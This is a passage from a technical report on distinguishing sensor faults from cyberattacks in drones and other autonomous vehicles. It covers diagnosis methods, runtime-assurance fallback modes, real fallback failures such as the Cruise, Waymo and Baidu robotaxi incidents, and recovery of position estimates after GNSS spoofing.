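Each change has a limit, which Dash and colleagues set from 15 to 25 attack-free missions per vehicle:

limit = median change + 3 × standard deviation of the changes

DeLorean treats a sensor as attacked only if both changes exceed the limit, so a single jolt does not count as an attack. It checks this with a factor graph, which breaks one large probability calculation into small functions that each link a few quantities. Dash and colleagues rejected a Bayesian method that would have learned the probabilities from recorded attacks, because they could not know how many recordings would be enough. The method would also have given zero probability to any error missing from the recordings, and so would have classified the attacked sensor as healthy.

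In 100 simulated missions with attacks on one to four of the five sensor types, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors 95% of the time, compared with 56 to 62.5% for three methods that compared residuals with a threshold. On four real vehicles, DeLorean's average accuracy ranged from 92 to 98%. It was correct in every case when the attack affected one or two sensor types, and in 80 to 100% of cases when it affected more.

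In simulated wind without an attack, DeLorean wrongly identified a sensor as attacked in 5% of missions, compared with 15 to 20% for the other methods. Each method was tested on only 20 such missions, so DeLorean made one error and the others made three or four. The other methods were detectors that Dash and colleagues had adapted for diagnosis, because they knew of no earlier diagnosis method for such vehicles.

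The accuracy figures come from tests in which software added false values to the readings, including offsets of 5 to 50 m in satellite position. A drift of 2 m/s adds only 0.2 m between readings taken ten times a second. The lowest limit for satellite position on any of the test vehicles was 2.5 m, so this rule would probably not identify the receiver in the survey aircraft's attack. The comparisons in the table above would suit a slow drift better.

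DeLorean also assumes that an attack is under way. A gyroscope that broke suddenly could produce the same two large changes, which DeLorean would attribute to an attack.

### Evidence about the cause

Roy and Dey developed a mathematical test for the cause. Their filter estimates the unexplained push on a system, and the test compares it with the pushes that faults and attacks can produce:

score = distance from the nearest possible attack − distance from the nearest possible fault

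A negative score indicates an attack, and a positive score indicates a fault. In the simulated system, an attack pushes two quantities in the ratio 3 to 2, and a fault pushes them in the ratio 2 to 5. An estimated push of (3, 2) is at distance 0 from the attack line and about 2.0 from the fault line. The score is the first distance minus the second, or about −2.0.

The test requires engineers to know in advance what each fault looks like. It also assumes that a fault and an attack never occur together and that the sensor readings can be trusted. Even then, the score for a simulated fault wrongly indicated an attack for the first 0.2 s, until the filter had settled. If an attacker can affect the system exactly as a fault would, no calculation on these measurements can tell the two apart. Roy and Dey call this a fault-mimicking attack. For example, malicious code that gradually reduces power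 to the survey aircraft's motor could look just like wear.

A second detector can supply some of the missing evidence. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) places one detector with the controller and another with the machinery. The controller's detector checks whether the readings it receives fit the commands the controller sent. The machinery's detector checks whether the commands that arrive fit the readings the machinery sent. If a motor breaks, the readings no longer fit the commands, but the controller still responds to them correctly, so only the controller's detector reacts. If an attacker alters the commands on the way and forges readings to match, the machinery's detector can still detect the attack.

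Xue and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. It suits attacks on the data that pass between the controller and the machinery, whereas satellite spoofing changes the signal before it reaches the sensor. During spoofing, both detectors would receive the same false position, and the result would look like a sensor fault.

Computer records can narrow the cause further. *CyPhERS* (2023) describes a method that combines network and physical data into a signature for each event. In tests on a system of tanks, pumps and valves, the signatures indicated the type of event, the affected component and, for attacks, where the attacker was. None of the three comparison methods could show that an anomaly came from a cyberattack.

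*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a measurement from an energy device through the network and into the control program. In one case the device measured about 1.16 million, but the network packet and the program's log both showed 1.43 million, so someone had changed the value before it reached the program. In another case all three records agreed, but a later value inside the program was wrong, which pointed to an attack on the program's memory.

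The method got one of its five cases wrong, in a scenario designed to mislead it. The device had a real fault, but an attacker had also slightly altered the packet, and the analysis attributed the failure to false data. An operator who acted on that result would have left the fault unrepaired. Human analysts still have to select the relevant records and interpret the matches, which is too slow for a decision in flight.

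On the survey aircraft, a similar comparison could expose malicious code that changes a position between the receiver and the navigation program, but not spoofing, because every record would contain the same false position. Evidence of spoofing has to come from the radio signal or other sensors.

### An illustrative probability

Suppose the survey aircraft has established that its receiver is wrong. In this invented example, receiver faults occur twice and spoofing once per 1,000 flight hours, so the chance of spoofing starts at one in three. The received signal strength jumps as the position drifts in 60% of attacks and 2% of faults. Per 1,000 hours, that makes 0.6 attacks with a jump and 0.04 faults with a jump:

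chance of spoofing after a jump = (1 × 0.60) ÷ (1 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.02) = 0.6 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 94%

If there is no jump, the chance falls to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.96), or about 17%.

The result depends on the attacker behaving as the designers expected. A careful spoofer can raise the power slowly or keep it close to that of the real signal:

| Share of attacks with a jump | Chance of spoofing after a jump | Chance of spoofing without a jump |
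|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 17% |
| 30% | 88% | 26% |
| 2%, the same as for faults | 33% | 33% |
| None | 0% | 34% |

If every attacker suppresses the jump but the software still uses the 60% figure, it computes a 17% chance of spoofing when the true chance is 34%. So although a jump is useful evidence of spoofing, the lack of one is poor evidence of a fault.

The starting rates matter just as much. If spoofing occurs once per 100,000 hours, a jump raises its probability to only 13%. False alarms from noise also have to be ruled out first. The survey aircraft raises about 32 of them per 1,000 hours, and if 2% coincide with a jump, the 94% drops to 47%. Good rates are hard to obtain. Kabaoglu and Sariel's collection of 1,396 real drone flights is the largest of its kind, but it covers only about 52 hours. At the example's fault rate, that many hours would produce 0.1 receiver faults on average.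 *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*, which concerns floodgate sensors, adds background factors such as easy physical access, a Wi-Fi connection and poor maintenance. These factors could help an operator choose a starting rate for a particular aircraft and place.

A second clue makes an attack harder to hide. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) uses both the received power and the distortion that appears when real and false signals of similar strength overlap. A strong false signal raises the power, and a weak one distorts the signal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that distortion appears in 80% of attacks without a jump and in 5% of faults. Distortion without a jump then makes spoofing 89% likely, even if every attacker suppresses the jump.

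Wesson and colleagues tested their detector on 27 recordings. One contained a laboratory attack that cancelled the real signal at first, which suppressed much of the evidence. The detector missed that attack in 24% of its decisions, but detected it on every satellite channel soon after the false signal began to pull the receiver away. A perfect version of the attack would escape detection, but the attacker would need to know the path to the antenna to within centimetres.

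### Whether to identify the cause before acting

Some designers would identify the cause first, because the right remedy depends on it. After a fault, for example, a spare receiver could let the survey continue. An aircraft that abandons its survey whenever a reading is doubtful is also easy to disrupt. The alternative is to choose a response that is safe whether the cause is a fault or an attack, and investigate later. The survey aircraft would then ignore the receiver and turn away from the forbidden zone.

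The short time available is a reason to act before diagnosing the cause. With b = 1 and h = 5, the 2 m/s attack takes 6 s to detect on average, which leaves 34 s for diagnosis. Only about 8 s remain at 5 m/s, and no time remains at 10 m/s. A few seconds can be enough to compare three speeds, but not for an analyst to examine network logs.

The consequences of a wrong decision also favor abandoning the flight. Suppose that crossing the zone is 100 times as bad as abandoning a flight, that a spare receiver cures every fault, and that every spoofed aircraft that continues will cross the zone. Continuing on the spare is then worthwhile only if the chance of spoofing is below 1%. Even without a signal jump, that chance is 17%. To justify continuing, the aircraft would need further evidence that is about 20 times as likely under a fault as under an attack, and would need it while still drifting.

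A wrong label can matter little when both causes require the same response. Wesson and colleagues' detector flagged every attack in the ordinary spoofing recordings but labelled the spoofing as jamming more than four-fifths of the time. They assigned this mistake a penalty of 0.2, compared with 1 for missing the spoofing, because the receiver stops reporting a position whether it detects spoofing or jamming.

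Identifying the cause first makes more sense where attacks are rare. If spoofing occurs once per 100,000 hours, the chance of spoofing when there is no jump is 0.2%, or 0.5% if every attacker suppresses the jump. Both are below 1%, so the aircraft could reasonably switch to the spare and continue. When there is a jump, the chance is 13%, which would still justify turning away.

Acting before the cause is known also requires a response that is safe for both an attack and a fault, and there may not be one. Dash and colleagues note that landing after an alarm could put a drone in dangerous terrain or in the attacker's hands. Distrusting every sensor can also be unsafe. When a recovery method did this during an attack on two of a drone's five sensor types, the drone climbed to 18 m instead of 10 m because it had no live altitude reading. It is therefore worth finding the affected part before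 choosing a response if there is time, even if the cause is still unknown.

Once the survey aircraft is clear of the zone, it can test the spare receiver without relying on it. If the spare agrees with the camera while the original does not, a fault becomes more likely. But an attacker who notices the turn might stop transmitting, so one successful test does not rule out an attack.

### What to record and report

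Bulusu lists poor forensic visibility across software and physical systems among four structural gaps in research, and argues that operators need to see why a failure happened. Ahsan and colleagues' analysis depends on several matching records, including a history of normal operation for comparison. The survey aircraft's log should therefore contain:

- each sensor's raw readings, the values that reached the flight computer and the values the navigation program used
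- the receiver's signal strength and distortion
- commands to the motor and control surfaces, and messages over the datalink
- residuals, thresholds and alarms
- the results of software checks, including missing results
- every change of mode, with the reason for it

Storing 200 four-byte values 50 times a second takes about 144 MB an hour, so the aircraft can keep a log of the whole flight. A log that began at the alarm would miss the start of a slow attack, which may be the most useful part.

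The log needs a clock separate from the receiver's, because an attack on the receiver's time could otherwise put logged events in the wrong order. Four of the six spoofing recordings that Wesson and colleagues used were attacks of this kind. Ahsan and colleagues rely on the order of events and expect moderate clock errors to do little harm. Losing logs does more harm, especially logs of the path between the device and the program, because the analysis may then miss the pattern that identifies the cause.

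An intruder may also try to rewrite the log. Each entry can include a fingerprint of everything before it, built up like the register in measured boot, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the computer could recompute all the fingerprints, so the aircraft should regularly copy the latest one to a second computer or to the ground. This protects entries made before the intrusion, but the intruder can still write false ones afterwards.

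The operator needs a short report as soon as the aircraft changes mode. It might give when the disagreement began, which part the aircraft has stopped using, both position estimates, what the aircraft is doing now and when it needs a decision by. The report should list the cause as undetermined unless the evidence is strong, and include the evidence so the operator can judge it. Air traffic control needs to know promptly if the aircraft may leave its assigned airspace, and operators of nearby aircraft need a warning if spoofing is likely. The manufacturer and the owner's security staff can receive the full log later. Detailed residuals and thresholds should be encrypted in transit, because an attacker could use them to plan an attack that is harder to detect.

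If the link is down, the aircraft should act without waiting for a reply, store its report and send it when contact returns. The operator also needs a way to notice that the link is down. If the aircraft normally sends a status message every 10 s, three missed messages could start the operator's lost-link procedure after about 30 s. The operator would then be too late to stop a 5 m/s drift but could still warn others.

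A compromised link or mission computer could keep reporting normal status. The flight computer should therefore sign its own status messages with a key that the mission computer cannot read, and include a fresh random number from the ground, as in remote attestation. A second radio would help if the first is jammed or its software is suspect. If the flight computer itself is compromised, its signature proves little, and the operator needs an outside source, such as radar or a ground camera, to locate the aircraft.

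## Falling back to a safe reduced mode

The operator may not read the survey aircraft's status report for some time, so the aircraft has to act on its own first. Its response must be safe whether the receiver is broken or spoofed, and it must begin while there is still room to turn. Engineers can prepare by building a second, much simpler flight mode and deciding in advance when it takes over.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

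The software that flies a survey well is usually too complex to verify fully, especially if it contains learned components. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which uses such software without relying on it for safety. Designs of this kind now usually go by the name of runtime assurance. In the survey aircraft, the design would work like this:

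1. A complex controller flies the aircraft in normal operation.
2. A trusted controller stands ready. It can only keep the aircraft level, turn it away from the forbidden zone and fly it home, so it is small enough to verify thoroughly.
3. Once a second, a monitor calculates whether the trusted controller could still keep the aircraft safe if it had to take over.
4. If that is about to become doubtful, a switch disconnects the complex controller and connects the trusted one.

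The monitor checks only where the aircraft is and where it could be a few seconds later, so it works the same way whether the complex controller is faulty, compromised or just badly tuned. The design therefore meets NIST's condition that withstanding an attack should not depend on detecting it. By contrast, the backup module in the test car of Tsai and colleagues takes over only when a detector reports a problem. It preserves more of the car's abilities but gives no protection against an attack the detector misses.

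### When to switch

The trusted controller cannot rescue the aircraft from every position. At 20 m/s and 10 m from the zone, with the nose pointing at it, no controller could turn in time. Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning all combinations of position, speed and heading from which the trusted controller can keep the aircraft safe from then on. The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only if

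Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state, and T is the time until the next check plus the time the switch takes. Reach(x, T) contains every state the complex controller could bring the aircraft to within T, even with the worst possible commands. If any of these states is outside R, the monitor has to switch now, because by the next check it may be too late.

For the survey aircraft, the next check is 1 s away, switching takes 2 s and turning away takes 8 s. If the aircraft approaches the zone at a sideways speed v throughout, it needs

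distance = v × (1 + 2 + 8) = 11v

A compromised complex controller could point the aircraft straight at the zone, which makes v 20 m/s and the distance 220 m. The survey line is 100 m from the zone, so the monitor would never allow the complex controller to fly the line.

Instead of moving the line, the designers could limit what the complex controller may do. Suppose the flight computer rejects any command that would point the aircraft more than about 11.5 degrees towards the zone. In still air, the sideways speed then cannot exceed 4 m/s and the distance falls to 44 m, so the survey can go ahead. The limit also allows more time to detect spoofing. A false drift of 10 m/s previously left no time for detection, but now it can push the aircraft sideways at only 4 m/s. The aircraft would take 25 s to cross the 100 m margin, which leaves 15 s for detection.

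This guarantee assumes that the trusted controller is correct, that the control surfaces work as the controller's designers expected, and that the monitor and the switch run where an intruder in the complex controller cannot alter them. It also assumes that the sensors are right, which is no longer true under spoofing. During the 2 m/s attack, the receiver reports a distance of 100 m all the way to the zone. Because 100 is more than 44, a monitor that relies on the receiver never switches.

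The remedy is to test every position that the evidence allows:

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R for every x consistent with the evidence

The cumulative-sum detector makes this practical because it limits how far a hidden attack can move the aircraft. With b = 1 and h = 5, and ignoring noise, an attacker who avoids the alarm can add at most 5 + t metres of error in t seconds. After the aircraft confirms its position against a landmark, it may therefore stay on the line while

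100 − (5 + t) > 44

which gives 51 s. With b = 0.25 and h = 18, the hidden error is at most 18 + 0.25t metres, and the aircraft can wait 152 s between landmarks. Both figures assume that the camera and the inertial unit are reliable. Over the calm lake the camera is not, and the limits no longer hold.

### The record in fighter aircraft

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, backs up a human pilot. The US Air Force began installing it in F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

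It acts so late because pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who lost consciousness and went into a steep dive during a training flight in Arizona in 2016. These cases are convincing because the pilots were often unconscious or disoriented, and ground collisions had long been a leading cause of death among F-16 pilots.

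The record is encouraging for the survey aircraft, but with one large reservation, because terrain does not move and nobody was trying to deceive these aircraft. A false position would make the system compare the aircraft's path with the wrong part of the map, so it might pull up over a plain or fail to pull up before a hill.

### Choosing what to give up

A single trusted controller that flies the aircraft home is a crude fallback, because many problems affect only some of the aircraft's functions. Engineers can instead rank the functions by the harm that losing them would cause, list the evidence each one needs, and withdraw a function only when its evidence has failed.

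The survey aircraft's first priority is to stay in the air, which requires a working inertial unit and sound flight software. It can stay out of the forbidden zone without knowing its exact position, but it needs an upper limit on its position error. It can find its way home with an error of a few hundred metres. Accepting new commands requires an authenticated datalink, and survey work requires a mission computer that has passed its software check. Surveying beside the zone ranks last because it requires evidence that nearly all of these conditions hold at once.

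| Evidence that has failed | What the aircraft gives up | What it still does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Flies every line, including the one 100 m from the zone |
| No landmark for 50 s | Lines within 300 m of the zone | Surveys the other lines and looks for a landmark |
| Camera, for example over water | Lines within 300 m of the zone | Crosses up to 60 s of water, then looks for a landmark |
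| Datalink | Changes to the plan | Finishes the approved line and flies home |
| Mission computer's software check | Survey work and any route from that computer | Flies home on a route stored in the flight computer |
| Receiver | Lines within 300 m of the zone | Turns away, then surveys other lines by camera and landmarks |
| Receiver and camera | Anything that needs a position for long | Flies a fixed heading away from the zone until the camera works again or it has to land |
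| Inertial unit | Controlled flight | Comes down at once, by parachute if it has one |

The 300 m figure comes from the switching condition. Without a camera to check the receiver against, a spoofer might push the aircraft sideways at the full 4 m/s without triggering an alarm. The lake takes 60 s to cross, so an aircraft that confirmed its position at the near shore could be 240 m off its line at the far shore. If its line were 300 m from the zone, it would still be 60 m away, more than the 44 m it needs, whereas on a line 100 m from the zone it would have crossed the boundary after 25 s.

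In the table, the response to losing the receiver is very different from the response to losing both the receiver and the camera, because position error soon grows much faster with inertial navigation than with the camera. If the camera's speed estimate is wrong by 0.25 m/s, the aircraft is 150 m off after a ten-minute flight home. The inertial unit's speed error grows by 0.02 m/s every second, so its position error after t seconds is 0.01t² metres. That is 36 m after one minute but 3.6 km after ten, so inertial navigation is accurate enough for crossing a lake but not for the flight home.

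The six kinds of evidence in the table (landmarks, camera, datalink, mission computer, receiver and inertial unit) can fail together. Each can be good or bad, which makes 64 combinations. Designers do not need a separate mode for each combination if the aircraft gives up everything listed in the rows that apply and takes the action in the lowest of those rows. For example, with the datalink and the receiver both bad, it would survey by camera but accept no new commands. Someone still has to check all 64 combinations for any where this rule gives a bad result.

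### Weakening requirements by calculation

A fixed table is easy to inspect, but it allows only the steps its designers thought of. Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, let the software calculate how much to give up. Engineers write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Chu and Garlan apply it to an uncrewed underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. One requirement is that whenever visibility drops below 20 m, the vehicle must come within 10 m of the pipeline in the next 5 s:

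visibility < 20 ⇒ eventually, within [0, 5] s, distance < 10

Each requirement in this language has a robustness, the margin by which the vehicle meets or misses it. If the vehicle must always have more than 100 N of thrust and the thrust falls from 110 to 80 N, the robustness is −20. Weakening the requirement to 70 N raises the robustness to +10, so the degree of weakening is 30.

Degradation then becomes an optimisation problem. When something goes wrong, the software searches for the smallest weakening of the requirements that would let some sequence of actions satisfy them, according to its model of the vehicle and the water. When conditions improve, it searches for the largest strengthening. The designers set the limits in advance. Here the time allowed for reaching the pipeline could rise from 5 s to at most 15 s, and the required thrust could fall from 100 N to no less than 50 N.

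In 100 simulated missions with random thruster failures and changes in visibility, Chu and Garlan compared this method with TOMASys, an existing method whose responses engineers fix at design time. The vehicle inspected an average of 86 m of pipeline with the new method, 74% more than the 50 m with TOMASys. The distance also varied more between missions with the new method, with a standard deviation of 37 m compared with 23 m. The new method roughly doubled the total robustness for the visibility requirement, but the distance inspected is the fairer measure because the method optimises robustness directly.

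The calculation added 0.35 s on average to a control cycle of 0.5 s. This caused no visible delays in the simulation, but an average so close to the limit leaves little room for a difficult case or a slower computer. In under 2% of cycles the software found no solution, so it would need a fixed fallback. In principle, the vehicle should degrade whenever its surroundings could behave in a way that defeats every possible response. Checking this continuously takes too much computing, so the prototype degrades only when an event on a list occurs, such as a thruster failure. An attack that matches no listed event would not trigger degradation.

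Chu and Garlan say that the method does not suit safety requirements that allow no compromise, such as avoiding collisions. In the survey aircraft, the method could widen the spacing between photographs or lower the speed. The boundary of the forbidden zone would have to stay outside the calculation, and the monitor and the trusted controller would enforce it.

### Cars, spacecraft and drones

A road vehicle's usual fallback is to stop. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. SAE International uses the term in J3016, its standard defining the levels of driving automation. A level 4 vehicle has to reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over.

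The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objects that the definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard, so almost any stop can qualify. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a moving lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not. A buyer who reads "achieves a minimal risk condition" on a specification sheet therefore can't tell whether the car would park at the kerb or stop in the middle of a motorway.

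Some designs bring in a remote operator before the car stops. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2025) describes an onboard monitor that checks whether a safe zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles. It can pass decisions, and then control, to a person in a command centre. The method assumes a fast network along the route, so the car needs another fallback in case the connection is lost.

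The Aerospace Corporation publishes SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them. SPARTA's *Complete compromise or corruption of running state* distinguishes ordinary safe mode, which deals with hardware faults and operational problems, from a "cyber-safe mode". In this second mode, the spacecraft shuts down or isolates nonessential functions and runs from a verified copy of its software, which hardware protects from the normal flight software and from ordinary commands. Authentication and encryption stay on. If a spacecraft in trouble accepted unauthenticated commands, as a designer who thinks only of breakdowns might allow so that engineers can reach it by any means, an attacker could cause the trouble in order to send commands.

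SPARTA also requires that automatic responses to an attack fit the spacecraft's fault management, and treats any that don't as unsafe. On the survey aircraft, for example, if the intrusion detector restarted the flight computer while the trusted controller was turning away from the zone, nothing would be in control until the restart finished.

An aircraft "cannot simply pull over to the side of the road", as *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) puts it. A drone in trouble usually returns to its launch point, loiters or lands, and each of these can be the wrong choice:

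| Response | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A reliable position and enough battery for the trip | A spoofer can lead the drone to a false home |
| Loiter | A reliable position and a problem that will pass | With a false drift of 2 m/s, the drone moves 600 m in five minutes while it appears to circle one spot |
| Land | Knowledge of what is below | The drone may come down on people, in water or near a thief |

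Landing needs particular care because it seems like the cautious choice but can be difficult. The drone has to find sites, compare the risk to people at each and then reach one, perhaps with damaged controls. For the survey aircraft, planners could do much of this work before take-off by marking several fields along the route and storing their locations in the flight computer.

### Fallbacks that went wrong

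On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It was designed to pull over after many kinds of collision, and it then did so, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

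Pulling over after a side impact makes sense because it clears the lane, but it requires evidence that nobody is under or beside the car, which the taxi did not have. Cruise later changed the software in its 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. Regulators withdrew the company's permit, and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Cruise eventually ceased operations. A mode table would have to treat movement after a collision as a function that needs its own evidence, even when the movement is part of the fallback.

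The Sydney drone-show failure is harder to judge. On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a display over the harbour, though nobody was hurt. The operator, SkyMagic, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency. SBS News reports in *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* that some drones began fail-safe landings because their positions were no longer accurate enough, and those that reached the edge of the permitted area shut down and fell. Most landed in the water, but six came down on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*.

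SkyMagic says the system reacted safely and no drone left the safety boundary. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet* reports that SkyMagic's pilots also stopped the whole fleet in the air and then brought the unaffected drones home. The company saw no sign of foul play. Australia's transport accident investigator, ATSB (2026), expected to complete its own inquiry in the last quarter of the year, so the technical explanation so far comes from the operator.

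If that account is right, the boundary rule worked as intended, because a drone falling inside an empty exclusion area is better than one flying over a crowd. But the rule relies on the drone's position estimate, and poor position accuracy was the reason for the landings. With a larger error, a drone could have shut down in the wrong place or crossed the boundary undetected. A boundary check needs position evidence that does not fail together with the navigation.

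An earlier show in Melbourne, in July 2023, suggests that a swarm can carry on despite errors when its fallback is too weak. Shortly after launch, the pilot of the 500-drone swarm saw that several aircraft were out of position. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* records that the swarm still moved off automatically towards the show area, with further errors on the way.

### When a whole fleet falls back at once

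Stopping can be safe for one car but dangerous when hundreds do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

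*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. SFCTA also writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must count stops, because Waymo had only about 800 cars in the area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

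CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 employees are on duty at any time to help the company's global fleet. A rough calculation shows why this was enough on ordinary days. If 400 cars each need help once an hour and each answer takes 30 s, about seven requests arrive a minute, and 70 people can answer 140. If all 400 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits almost three minutes, even if no other car in the fleet needs help. Cars that block one another then cause further requests. CBS News also reports that the cars lost their mobile connection, which Waymo's account does not mention. If so, more staff would not have helped those cars.

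Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less at dark junctions, which addresses one cause of simultaneous requests. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported gridlock involving Waymo cars during that year's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

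A similar failure in China put passengers in more danger. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

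Baidu had not disclosed the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although it had resumed a limited service in outlying districts. 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered each car's minimal-risk response. It adds that a draft national standard would require vehicles to handle such a loss safely with their onboard systems. That requirement is sensible whatever the cause in Wuhan, because a car that can reach the kerb alone needs remote help much less urgently.

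The owner of 100 survey aircraft faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If one spoofer made them all fly home to a single runway, and each landing took two minutes, the last aircraft would land after more than three hours. With battery reserves of 30 minutes, only about 15 would land in time. The fleet needs several landing sites, a landing order that works without a datalink, and modes that let many aircraft carry on elsewhere.

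### Attackers who trigger the fallback

An attacker can try to trigger any automatic fallback on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no technical knowledge. A cheap jammer could ground a drone that lands whenever it loses its datalink. Some owners may conclude that a machine with sensitive alarms and a strict automatic response is easier to disable than one without them.

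Removing the fallback would be worse, because a spoofer could then steer the survey aircraft into the forbidden zone instead of merely interrupting its work. But the objection counts against fallbacks that give up more than they must. Suppose an hour's flight includes 12 minutes beside the zone. If the aircraft lands as soon as its receiver seems unreliable, the owner can lose the whole flight, and perhaps the aircraft, to a few seconds of spoofing. Under the mode table, the owner loses those 12 minutes, a fifth of the work, to a spoofer who transmits all day, and the spoofer has to keep transmitting, which lets others locate the transmitter.

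Designers can apply this reasoning to every entry in the table by identifying the easiest attack that would cause it and comparing the difficulty of that attack with the resulting loss. Jamming a datalink is easy, so losing the link should do little harm. Making the receiver, the camera and the inertial unit all appear unreliable at once is much harder, so a more drastic response is acceptable in that case.

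An attacker may also force a system into its degraded mode because that mode is easier to attack. If the survey aircraft stopped authenticating commands after a navigation alarm, a thief could spoof the receiver to trigger the alarm and then order the aircraft to land. The aircraft should therefore keep its security checks in every mode, as SPARTA requires of spacecraft. The conditions for leaving a degraded mode are as important as those for entering it, because a spoofer could transmit in short bursts to make the aircraft repeatedly leave the survey line and return until its battery runs low.

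Reduced modes that are useful elsewhere cannot help an owner who needs the aircraft only at the line beside the zone. A spoofer can keep the aircraft away from that line for as long as the transmitter runs, so the owner will have to find the transmitter or use an aircraft that can navigate there without satellites.

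## Recovering control, software and permissions

Once the spoofer stops transmitting, the survey aircraft might return to its line. It may first need to recover its position estimate, its software, and its permission to fly beside the forbidden zone. Restoring the software does not correct a position estimate that is wrong by 64 m, and correcting the estimate does not remove an intruder from the mission computer. Even if both are sound, restoring permission too early puts the aircraft beside the zone when the next burst of spoofing starts.

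### Recovering the position estimate

One way to replace a false position is to go back to data from before the attack and calculate forward. DeLorean, which Dash and colleagues also use to diagnose attacked sensors, does this in four steps:

1. During normal operation, it records the vehicle's state in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 s, depending on the vehicle. When a window ends without an alarm, it deletes the window before.
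2. When an alarm sounds, it discards the current window, which the attack may have corrupted, and keeps the previous one.
3. It takes the last state in that window and applies every command since then to a motion model, one step at a time, until it reaches the present.
4. It uses the result only in place of the attacked sensors and keeps the live readings from the others. The recovery controller steers on this combination.

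The estimate gets worse with time because each step starts from the result of the last, and no outside measurement corrects it. A constant speed error adds the same distance every second, while an error in measured acceleration, as in the inertial unit, adds an increasing distance. If a model that works only from commands also omits a steady crosswind of 5 m/s, the survey aircraft will be 100 m from its calculated position after 20 s.

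The survey aircraft can estimate its position better by adding up the movement its camera measures. In the 2 m/s attack, the alarm sounds after about 6 s, when the receiver's position is wrong by 12 m. If the aircraft starts from a position recorded 20 s before the alarm and the camera error is 0.25 m/s, the new estimate is wrong by 5 m at the alarm and 20 m a minute later. With the inertial unit alone, the errors are 4 m and 64 m.

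Recovery has to start from a state saved before the attack began, which is difficult if the attack is slow. Dash and colleagues based their window lengths on the 15 to 18 s for which a stealthy attack on satellite navigation could escape their detector. In one test, a gradually increasing error still got into the saved history and moved a simulated drone 3.3 m off its path. The drone recovered because the error was small.

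For the survey aircraft, the more sensitive detector setting (b = 0.25, h = 18) catches over 98% of the 0.5 m/s attacks within 190 s. Returning to the position estimate from 190 s before the alarm would therefore avoid nearly all of them. However, a camera error of 0.25 m/s would add up to 48 m of position error over those 190 s, which is more than the roughly 35 m by which the average slow attack has falsified the position when the alarm sounds. This detector setting needs a better-calibrated camera anyway, and a camera error of 0.05 m/s would reduce the 48 m to about 10 m.

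Dash and colleagues compared DeLorean with three earlier methods on a simulated quadcopter and a simulated rover. SSR replaces sensor readings with a model's predictions, PID-Piper uses a second, learned controller, and LQR-O treats every sensor as compromised as soon as an alarm sounds. They counted a mission as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination.

| Sensor types attacked | SSR | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
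|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
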